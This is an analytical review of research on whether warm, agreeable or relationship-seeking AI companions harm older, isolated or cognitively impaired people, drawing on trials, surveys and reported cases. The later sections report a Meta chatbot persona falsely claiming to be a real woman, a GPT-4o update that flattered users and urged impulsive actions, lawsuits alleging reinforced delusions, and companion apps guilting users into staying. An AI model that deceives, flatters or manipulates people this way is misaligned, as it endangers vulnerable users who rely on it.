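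Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing whether isolation makes people more susceptible. In their three-week study of 1,364 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, people with weaker social networks did not respond more strongly to the sycophantic assistant on any of the main outcomes. Neither did people who were more agreeable or who trusted AI advice more at the start. This is evidence against the claim that sycophancy mainly affects isolated people. But a small social network isn't the same as loneliness, which people can feel even when they live with others. The main outcomes also included where people preferred to seek advice, but not whether they had judged a quarrel well.

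Distress is harder to study because researchers have a duty to avoid causing it. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts for the live chat and instructed the assistant to let people skip sensitive subjects. Participants also had to complete eight turns of typed conversation and pass an attention check, which would exclude many people with dementia or in crisis. The effect on someone who asks whether his family would be better off without him could be much larger, or of a different kind.

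Isolation might also matter in a way these single conversations couldn't show. Everyone rated their behaviour within minutes, before anyone else could disagree with the assistant. A person who goes home to a frank husband or sister may soon hear the other side, and the effect may fade. The widower may not hear it, because he has just hung up on his daughter, the person most likely to tell him that he was unfair.

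## Studies with older adults and people with cognitive impairment

Most participants in the experiments on tone and agreement were younger than the people critics worry about most. Mathur and colleagues tested an assistant's manner on older adults, but they asked what participants thought of the assistant, which doesn't show whether participants would have caught its mistakes. Other researchers have studied which companions older people would be willing to use and how they use them at home.

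### A kindly Robin and a brusque one

In the first Robin experiment, the 70 participants watched cartoon storyboards in which the box-shaped assistant gave an older person a reminder or a warning and then explained why it had spoken. Half heard the kindly version and half the brusque one, with these median ratings:

| Rating | Scale | Kindly Robin | Brusque Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.35 |
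| Self-reported reliance | 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 1 to 5 | 4.07 | 3.75 |
| Likeability | 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 3.40 |
| Empathy | 0 to 100 | 59 | 38 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but the one for trust was fairly small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the kindly Robin would give the higher trust rating about 67% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

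The written comments come closest to supporting the critics. Mathur and colleagues report that people paid less attention to the facts in Robin's explanations than to how supportive its tone was, especially for routine reminders. But Robin's facts were never wrong, so people had little reason to focus on them.

*The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports results from a larger sample of 140 people in four groups of 35, who heard a kindly, brusque, outgoing or reserved Robin. The kindly and brusque groups are almost certainly the same 70 people as in the earlier paper. The test results for empathy match exactly once converted to the same scale, and so do all seven correlations between how agreeable participants were themselves and how they rated the brusque Robin. Only the outgoing and reserved groups are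 new, so the larger paper does not replicate the original comparison between the kindly and brusque versions.

In the larger paper, the trust result depends heavily on the analysis. The first version tested all four groups together and found reliable differences only in empathy and likeability (for trust, p = 0.151). A revised version compared the kindly and brusque groups directly, corrected for the number of tests, and found differences on six measures, including trust. Both approaches are defensible, but the direct comparison is better suited to a question about kindness because the other two groups dilute the overall test. Still, the evidence that people liked the brusque Robin less is stronger than the evidence that they trusted it less.

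The revised analysis also undermines the short paper's conclusion that kindness matters less in an emergency. That conclusion relied on a significant difference in trust that appeared only for routine reminders, but a difference can be significant in one setting and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. When the team compared the two settings directly, using all 140 people, they found no reliable difference in how much kindness affected trust.

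Robin's explanations either referred to what the user had told it before or cited current readings from sensors in the home. In emergencies, people preferred explanations that cited the sensors, which raised self-reported reliance by 0.36 points and trust by 0.25. Across the two settings combined, citing sensors improved trust and three other ratings for the reserved Robin but made no detectable difference to any of the four for the kindly Robin. The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that kindness makes people less attentive to evidence, because the gap between the kindly and brusque versions was similar whichever evidence Robin cited.

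The kindly and brusque versions of Robin also differed in more than manner. On rubbish day, the kindly version said it "might be a helpful time to nudge you" and recalled that the user likes to take the rubbish out on Thursday mornings. The brusque version warned that skipping the job "would just repeat that mess", recalling that he had failed to do it before. The researchers reviewed the explanations for consistency, but a reminder of a past failure would probably be unwelcome in any tone.

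Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no neutral version. The reserved Robin, which said things like "I'm reminding you now", is the closest to a plain, civil assistant. People thought it less empathetic than the kindly version, but the team detected no difference in how much they liked the two. They clearly preferred the reserved version to the brusque one. Some called the reserved version "calm" and "analytical", and others "curt" or "machine like". Rudeness probably explains much of why the brusque version did poorly, but with groups of 35, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for kindness over reserve.

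In the larger paper, Mathur and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to build warmth into explanations for older adults. By warmth they mean respectful, cooperative and non-judgemental language, which is hard to object to and needn't include praise or sympathy. But they base this advice on ratings of an assistant that was always right. If a sensor had failed and participants had still trusted the warm Robin more, that would have been evidence of over-trust. The researchers recognise this danger and recommend that future studies vary the quality of the evidence.

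Participants also rated Robin after watching it speak to someone else, without ever using it themselves. The team found no effect of personality on perceived intelligence, but 52% of the intelligence ratings were at the top of the scale. The team could rule out a medium-sized effect, but not a small one.

The participants probably included few of the people the critics describe. The team recruited them through an online research platform and accepted only those who had been active on it for at least a year and had nearly all their work approved. In the larger sample, the average age was 66, and 84% had more than a little experience with voice assistants.

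### Companions that older people say they would use

People might behave differently with an assistant they have talked to. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to try Ami Chat, a spoken chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. It replied in short, colloquial phrases. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes the results, which appeared in the journal *Innovation in Aging*.

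Practical matters, such as how easy people found Ami Chat to use and how healthy they felt, explained 26% of the variation in their intention to use it. Three impressions of the chatbot explained another 27%: how human it seemed, how genuine and responsive it felt, and how much talking to it resembled talking to a friend. People who felt closer to the chatbot were keener to use it, which supports the claim that a friendly manner attracts users. But among people who felt equally close to it, those who found it more human-like were less keen.

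Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out this important qualification about closeness, reporting only that people who saw the chatbot as more human-like were less inclined to use it. In the pilot study, *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025) had 32 people talk to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. In their statistical model, closeness was associated with a stronger intention to use the chatbot (coefficient 1.30), and human-likeness with a weaker one (−0.65).

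Large coefficients with opposite signs often mean that two ratings overlap heavily. Suppose that the model contained only these two ratings, both on a standardised scale, and that the correlation between them was ρ. Then:

share of variation explained = 1.30² + 0.65² − (2 × 1.30 × 0.65 × ρ)

correlation between human-likeness and intention = 1.30ρ − 0.65

The first quantity can't exceed 1, so ρ must be at least 0.66, which makes the second at least 0.2. On these assumptions, people who found Ami Chat more human-like were keener to use it overall, and less keen only when compared with others who felt equally close to it. The actual model may have included other ratings, which would change this calculation, and the larger study may have produced a different pattern. Even so, the negative coefficient doesn't show that making a companion less human-like will attract older users, because the change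 might also make it feel less close.

Rüth and Eifler (2026) avoided this difficulty with an experiment that varied human-likeness directly. Their participants were potential users of social chatbots, not only older people, and they reported slightly higher intentions to use the more human-like versions. Older adults may differ from others in this respect, or the two studies may have measured different things, since Rüth and Eifler varied the chatbot's appearance while the Singapore team asked people for their impressions of a single chatbot.

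A more worrying result from Singapore is that people who rated their health less positively were keener to use Ami Chat, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Reading Turchioe and colleagues similarly found that people with inadequate health literacy were more likely to have asked ChatGPT for medical information. Both results suggest that the people least able to check an answer may ask more questions, and so meet more errors even if they are no more trusting than anyone else. Neither result shows that a warm manner affects these people more strongly.

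Whether those errors matter depends on what people ask. For *Can an AI chatbot help older adults feel less lonely?*, Mikhail (2025) interviewed Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker who used the Singapore chatbot at least once a week, mostly for ideas about how to enjoy life. "It motivates me," she said. A poor suggestion about how to spend an afternoon does little harm, and the chatbot's cheerful manner may be much of the benefit.

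### At home with a companion

The Ami Chat study recorded first impressions after one session, and the researchers plan to follow people for longer. For a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, *Exploring Older Adults Perceptions of Personalities of LLM-Powered Conversational Companions*, Shahid (2025) had older adults try different personalities on a smart speaker based on a language model, first in a laboratory and then at home. The participants rated the personalities, kept diaries and gave interviews. They could tell the personalities apart, and in both settings they differed over which they preferred.

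This is some evidence against giving every older person the same gentle companion. It doesn't show that anyone's taste changed after living with the speaker, although a brief summary of the work by Mathur and colleagues could give that impression. Shahid recommends letting users choose a personality. This accommodates their tastes but doesn't solve the problem of over-trust, because they may be slowest to notice mistakes from the personality they like best.

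Some older people already live with commercial companion devices. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp with a screen beside it and is meant for isolated older people who live alone. It tracks medicines, offers to set up calls and starts conversations unprompted. New York State began a pilot in 2022 and Washington State in 2024. Since 2026, Washington's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, has covered the device.

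The robot ElliQ is a good test of the argument because it gives unsolicited advice. Its maker's code of ethics states that these recommendations are "often trusted and followed by the users". Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) analyse the code in *Building a companion*. In the code, the maker promises that ElliQ will be open about its limits, restrict how often it tries to start a conversation and encourage contact with other people. When a relative suggests a health goal, ElliQ asks the user about it and promotes it only if the user agrees.

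These are sensible rules, but Berlinger and colleagues studied the company's documents rather than its customers, so they can't show whether the rules work. Their analysis also isn't independent, because two of the seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as its chief executive. Berlinger and colleagues write that there are no long-term datasets yet on older adults' use of AI tools. To learn whether users' trust in ElliQ is deserved, researchers would need to record its recommendations, have experts judge them, and compare how often users follow the good and the bad ones.

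*Predicting Older Adults' Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025), an independent study of home robots, combined surveys with records of conversations between 191 people aged 65 and over and socially assistive robots, which are built to help through company and talk. Only 40.8% of the participants, about 78 people, actively interacted with their robots. Laboratory experiments can overstate both the benefits and the harms of a warm manner in practice, because everyone in a laboratory has to listen. If warmth persuades more people to talk to a companion, it could also cause some harm by exposing them to more of the companion's mistakes.

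### Does age itself make people more trusting?

The belief that older people are easily misled often enters this research as an assumption. Yazan and colleagues introduced their survey about ChatGPT and Google by warning that older adults are at higher risk because they are more prone to believe false information. They cited earlier work for this and did not test it themselves. Their survey found a pattern that fits the warning poorly, with trust in ChatGPT highest among people aged 30 to 40. Use also fell with age:

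| Age | People surveyed | Used both ChatGPT and Google daily |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 40 | 78% |
| 30–40 | 51 | 69% |
| 40–55 | 50 | 62% |
| Over 55 | 32 | 50% |

These figures probably understate the gap in use, because the team recruited only people who had tried both services, which excluded older people who avoid chatbots. The survey is also too small to provide much evidence about trust in later life. If ratings typically varied by about one point on the five-point scale, a comparison between the 32 people over 55 and the 51 aged 30 to 40 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 0.6 points.

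Even a solid finding that older people believe more false news stories would not settle whether they trust chatbots too much. People may judge a news story by their political loyalties or a lifetime of reading the same newspaper, but neither helps them judge a chatbot's answer about blood thinners. Knowing that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong probably matters more. In the six-question quiz, older people knew slightly less about chatbots, but knowing less could make them either too trusting or too wary.

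In the UK interviews, older people were wary of technology in general. Mathur and colleagues also cite research in which older adults were more likely than others to question AI systems and ask for explanations. Asking helps if the explanation reveals a mistake, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, and a courteous reply might leave the person more confident than before.

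*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023), by Chin, Desai and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment on politeness in which younger and older adults rated how pleasant a voice assistant was to talk to. Either a human experimenter or the assistant itself asked for the rating. Older adults gave higher ratings when the assistant asked, while younger adults gave similar ratings either way. Chin and colleagues suggest that older people are more inclined to keep up a friendly relationship with the machine.

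This is close to the effect that Heyselaar failed to find when repeating the experiment with the self-praising computer tutor, so the old result may still hold for older people talking to a voice assistant, even if it has disappeared for others at a desktop computer. If so, an older person might be more reluctant to tell a kind assistant that it is wrong. But people can be polite to a machine without believing it. A woman might thank her speaker for recommending ibuprofen, privately think the advice foolish, and ring the pharmacist. Studies that rely on ratings would count her as trusting, especially if the speaker itself asked her for the rating.

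Mathur and colleagues cite a study by Pradhan and colleagues in which older adults alternated between seeing a voice assistant as a companion and as "just a box with information", depending on how the conversation went. A warm manner may matter more while someone sees the device as a companion. If so, age alone would predict little, and researchers would do better to ask what a person was using the assistant for at the time.

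Age is also difficult to separate from experience. Many studies count both a 62-year-old who spent a career at a computer and an 88-year-old who has never owned one as older adults. Differences between today's generations may reflect what people learned at work, and if so, they may not apply to people who turn 80 in 2046. Changes in memory and attention are more likely to recur in later generations and are a stronger reason to expect problems.

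### People with memory loss or dementia

According to *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, studies of companion robots typically focus either on older adults with conditions such as dementia or on how well the technology performs, with less attention to the everyday concerns of people without impairments.

Many of those robots, however, have little bearing on over-trust. Berlinger and colleagues describe PARO and Joy for All, which resemble baby seals, puppies or cats and are meant to calm people with dementia without medication. A soft toy that responds to stroking can comfort someone and may raise questions about deception, but it can't give bad advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. ElliQ does give advice, but its makers designed it for a different group of older people.

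Designers are nonetheless developing talking assistants for people whose memory is failing. In 2022, Mathur worked with another team on one that helps people with mild cognitive impairment manage their medicines. People with this condition have more trouble with memory or thinking than is usual for their age, but can largely manage daily life. The team described its approach as collaborative. A relative who shares the device may catch mistakes the user misses, but someone who lives alone may not have that protection.

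Cognitive impairment may make people worse at telling an AI assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, for instance because they can't remember what their doctor told them. It may also make them more willing to accept any answer, or less willing if confusion makes them suspicious. A warm tone could then have a surprising effect, even if it increased everyone's willingness to accept answers equally.

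The lenient user from the earlier example had a sensitivity of about 1.4, and the warm tone moved her bias from −0.45 to −0.95. Now imagine a second user with the same biases but a sensitivity of only 0.5. If every question has a yes or no answer and the assistant is right 80% of the time, the results are as follows:

| | Wrong answers accepted, neutral tone | Wrong answers accepted, warm tone | User's accuracy, neutral tone | User's accuracy, warm tone |
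|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper judge | 40% | 60% | 82% | 84% |
| Poorer judge | 58% | 76% | 69% | 76% |

The poorer judge accepts more wrong answers than the sharper one in either tone. But she also gains more from the warm tone, because she rejects many correct answers when the tone is neutral. Warmth improves her accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the sharper judge. A person who can't evaluate advice may therefore be better off following a good adviser than relying on her own doubts.

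This weakens the claim that warmth must be worse for people with cognitive impairment, but it doesn't show that warmth is safe for them. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the assistant must be right about 88% of the time before warmth helps the poorer judge. If it does 20 times as much harm, which is quite plausible for a frail person asking about medicines, the figure is 97%. The calculation also assumes that a warm tone doesn't reduce her ability to tell good answers from bad, though it might.

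An assistant may be less accurate with someone who has memory loss, because many everyday questions, such as whether she has taken her tablets, depend on information that only she can supply. Half of Robin's explanations, for example, relied on what the user had said in the past. An assistant that relies on a confused person's memory can repeat her mistake back to her in a reassuring voice, and she may then take the agreement as confirmation. Sensors could help if they worked and someone maintained them.

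To support their argument, critics most need an experiment that gives older people both right and wrong answers, in both a warm and a plain tone, and records what they do. None of the studies of Robin, Ami Chat or Shahid's speaker did this. A good version would compare people with and without cognitive impairment, grouped by a memory test rather than by age. If critics are right, warmth should increase acceptance of wrong answers more among people with impaired memory, or make them worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. If warmth makes both groups more accepting to the same degree, the case against it would depend mainly on how accurate the assistant is and how much harm its errors cause.

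Such an experiment would be difficult to run fairly. Researchers who plant false answers normally correct them afterwards, but a participant with dementia might forget the correction and remember the falsehood. Researchers could limit this risk by involving a relative or carer and by using harmless questions, such as the opening hours of an invented museum. However, safer questions would reveal less about how the same person would respond if a kind-sounding assistant recommended the wrong painkiller.

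## Dependence over time: trials, surveys and reported cases

Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so researchers have to follow the same users over time to detect it. Several teams have had people talk to a chatbot every day for two to four weeks, and others have surveyed users a year apart. In the largest trial, a chatbot that behaved like a friend made people more attached to it but did not change how lonely they were on average. In surveys, heavy users tend to be worse off, although some may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely. The most serious harms appear in news reports and lawsuits, which often concern people too ill or too young for such trials.

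### Trials lasting weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which resembles addiction.

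The first version of the paper reported that voice had some advantages over text, which shrank with heavy use. The revised version found no significant effect of any assigned condition, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever condition they were assigned.

This last result is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the voice and topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and report more loneliness in the fourth week. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of ChatGPT makes people lonelier than a month without it.

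In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's manner much more precisely. They varied how "relationship-seeking" it was with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers can add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. At the highest of five settings (+1), the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At the lowest (−1), it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

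Each of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. The table compares the average for the two relationship-seeking settings with that for the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Rating, out of 100 | Difference made by relationship-seeking |
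|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Self-reported reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendlier model's lead on engagement fell from 11 points to 4 over the month, partly because people came to like the colder versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model and some sadness would be normal.

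The team also measured behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and about 44% did. People who had used the model for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as the 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, although the team had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, the relationship-seeking versions received no more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. The differences in the table all come from ratings, so this result is a reason to treat them with caution.

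Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting had risen while their liking for the model had fallen. They estimate that one more person would fit this profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about four percentage points. The classification depends on the direction of each person's ratings over four weeks and doesn't require that anyone had trouble stopping or neglected anything else, so it doesn't measure addiction. The evidence for the difference is also fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, or about 0.05 on the more usual two-sided test.

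The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, and people seldom need personal advice about policy. Still, someone who consults a plain assistant every night about a failing marriage may become more dependent than someone who asks a warm one about the news.

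Relationship-seeking made people feel slightly better immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. The team measured loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing before and after the trial, and combined the results into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over a month of light use.

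These average results don't rule out serious harm to a minority. Suppose a tenth of the participants were vulnerable, and the relationship-seeking versions lowered their emotional health by 0.3 standard deviations but had no effect on everyone else. The average would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within the interval. In the three-week sycophancy study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with weak social networks were no more affected than others, but that study varied how much the AI agreed with users, not how friendly it was.

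Relationship-seeking also involves more than warmth. It can include false statements, such as a model's claim to have had a difficult childhood. Kindness doesn't require such claims, so the trial doesn't show that ordinary kindness would have the same effects. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5, while people found the most effusive version off-putting. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved much like their test model at +0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be near the level that produces the most attachment.

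### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness?

To test whether a lonely person would be better off without a chatbot, researchers need to compare chatbot users with people doing something else, not just with users of another chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on users' social health or relationships.

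People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships. This fits the idea that lonely people respond more strongly to a companion. But the team did not assign anyone to want company or to see Replika as human, so other differences between people could explain the link. The main measure of impact also counted help and harm alike, so someone who said Replika had greatly improved her marriage would have received the same score as someone who said it had greatly damaged hers.

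In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

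In other experiments, by De Freitas and colleagues, AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Those experiments measured loneliness over periods from a single session to a week. A companion might reliably cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later, much as the mood benefit faded in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Temporary relief is still worth something to a person who is alone.

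The students in British Columbia were also surrounded by people their own age who were looking for friends, an alternative that many vulnerable people lack. For a housebound woman of 85, the realistic alternative to a chatbot might be television, and we can't tell from these trials which would be better for her.

All of these trials involved little exposure. Ten minutes a day for 21 days comes to three and a half hours, which a heavy user could exceed in a weekend. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review by Pi and Hunter of 17 studies of AI companionship over time, and reports that few tracked how people changed during the study instead of only comparing them before and after. A before-and-after comparison would not show that someone had improved for two weeks and then got worse.

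### Loneliness as cause and outcome

Surveys can follow people for longer than trials and include the heaviest users, but researchers can't use them to assign anyone to use a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that between 26% and 30% of them were using chatbots socially at each survey.

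The direction of the relationship depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use predicted feeling more isolated later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted greater chatbot use later, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Their results are better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely, but both could be true.

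If both are true, loneliness and chatbot use could feed each other. Suppose that each depends on both of their levels a month earlier, measured relative to the average person:

loneliness next month = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next month = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

Here a and c measure how much loneliness and use carry over from month to month, b is the effect of use on loneliness, and d is the effect of loneliness on use. If all four are positive, and a and c are below 1, the loop spirals upwards only if b × d is greater than (1 − a) × (1 − c). With invented values of 0.7 for a, 0.5 for c and 0.1 for both b and d, b × d is 0.01, below the 0.15 needed for a spiral. A lasting blow, such as the death of a spouse, would then raise loneliness about 7% more than it would without the loop. If b and d were equal, each would have to exceed about 0.39 to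 produce a spiral.

Weak effects in both directions therefore together make little difference to the average person. The loop could be much stronger for someone who has no other company, because each evening with the chatbot may replace one of the few remaining chances to see anyone. Averages from large surveys are very weak evidence about such a person.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked directly for this kind of displacement. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. About a year later, they resurveyed 439 of those users, 108 of whom had stopped using the app. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more.

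Continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, and in the team's model, less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The link was small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through reduced in-person contact. The team measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is uncertain. A man who loses his job may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, without the chatbot causing any of it. What happened to the 63% of the original sample who did not return is also unknown.

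Some surveys suggest that isolated people are at greater risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. This work comes from the same laboratory as the Character.AI study, so the two are not fully independent. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 users of AI companions and found that lonelier people felt more intimacy with them, though the strength of this link varied with age and with how insecure people were in their close relationships. Neither result can establish whether the companions did harm or lonely people were reasonably turning to them for comfort.

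*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* includes surveys with more positive results, in which long-term users who felt attached to their companions reported less loneliness and better wellbeing. According to the review, a survey of people who have used an app for years still measures them at only one point in time. People whom the app made miserable may have left it before the survey, which would make long-term users look happier than the full group of people who tried it.

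### Habit, attachment or addiction

Many researchers describe heavy chatbot use as an addiction, and some apply the criteria psychiatrists use to diagnose gambling addiction. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, these researchers look for signs such as preoccupation, a need for ever more use and distress on stopping. The review notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" because they see too little evidence that users suffer serious consequences or stop functioning normally.

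*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. With a share that high, the scale probably counts a good deal of ordinary use as dependence. The review warns that such scales may mix emotional reliance with practical reliance. An accountant who would struggle to work without a chatbot and a widow who can't sleep without talking to one might receive the same score, but they need different kinds of help.

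Counting hours of use isn't a much better way to measure dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* observes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a person's main way of coping with distress. A more informative test would be to ask people to cut down for a week, then record whether they managed it and what they did with the time.

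Guingrich and Graziano came close to such a test by checking whether people kept using Replika or word games after their trial ended. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the games had proved more habit-forming. This is good evidence against the idea that the average person will form a habit after three weeks with a companion. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, since these participants had joined a paid study and been given one.

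The role of warmth in dependence is uncertain. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* finds that people with problematic use tend to perceive chatbots as warm and trustworthy, and are more often lonely or anxious about their relationships. But spending hours a day with a chatbot may itself lead someone to see it as warm. Some companion apps also have features that encourage use far more directly than a kind tone does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six leading companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These messages kept people talking for longer. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes rewards for frequent use and characters that act as though they need the user to check on them every day. A developer could remove all of these features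 without making the chatbot less friendly.

Losing a chatbot can hurt. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the model for paying customers. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds links between such changes, users' existing vulnerabilities and their distress, but not proof that one caused another. Grief is evidence of attachment but not necessarily of harm, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. To call the attachment harmful dependence, we would also need to know whether the person had been unable to cut down or had lost touch with other people.

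### Reported cases

In August 2025, Reuters reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. According to Reuters, the chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He set out in the dark to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries three days later.

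Of the cases on record, this one comes closest to the critics' argument, because it combined an affectionate manner, a false statement and a cognitively impaired user. The man relied too much on the chatbot, but the case can't show how much its affection contributed. He had a reason to travel because the persona claimed to be real and invited him. A polite, businesslike chatbot could also have been dangerous if it had claimed to be a person and supplied an address. Laura, the exercise adviser in Bickmore's trial with older patients, was warm too, but its script included reminders that it was a computer character.

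OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. By the company's own account, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and this weakened another signal that had held sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

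The episode confirms that training on users' approval can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic, as the mathematics of preference training predicts. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that approval collected after one conversation overstates how much people will like a relationship-seeking model a month later, because its appeal fades. The update was withdrawn too soon to provide evidence about long-term dependence, and the earlier version that replaced it was still sycophantic.

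Several lawsuits allege much longer exposure. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and in the other three, users alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis. The complaints allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The following month, the estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs, including that she was spying on him, before he killed her and himself. If this is true, the harm extended beyond the user to his mother, and studies of users' own wellbeing would not measure harm to other people.

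These are allegations. A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, and its lawyers choose which parts of a conversation to quote. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits brought by families of teenagers who had died or come to harm after using Character.AI, but the settlements did not establish what had caused the harm.

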